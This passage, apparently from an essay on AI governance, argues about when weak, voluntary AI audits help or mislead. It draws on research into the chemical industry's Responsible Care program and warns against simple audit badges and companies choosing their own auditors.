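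The case for weak assurance is that people learn things by doing it that they could hardly learn by waiting for a perfect audit. Since *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* noted the lack of auditing techniques in 2020, evaluators have learned how to negotiate access, how much a short visit misses, and how to win the right to publish without a company's veto.

A voluntary program in the chemical industry had mixed results. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants owned by nonmembers from 1988 to 2001, when the program did not require outside certification. In two papers published in 2013, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but cut accidents by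 roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If AI follows the same pattern, weak oversight will help most with failures that cost the developer money, such as theft of its models, and least with harm to other people.

Weak assurance is therefore most likely to be worse than none when it produces a simple badge, the audited company can choose its auditor, and the public bears the losses. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) adds that an audit can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing it has meaningful consequences. So far, few AI audits have such consequences. Until they do, evaluators can at least avoid badges and state the limits of each result, which gives customers and legislators less reason to become complacent.
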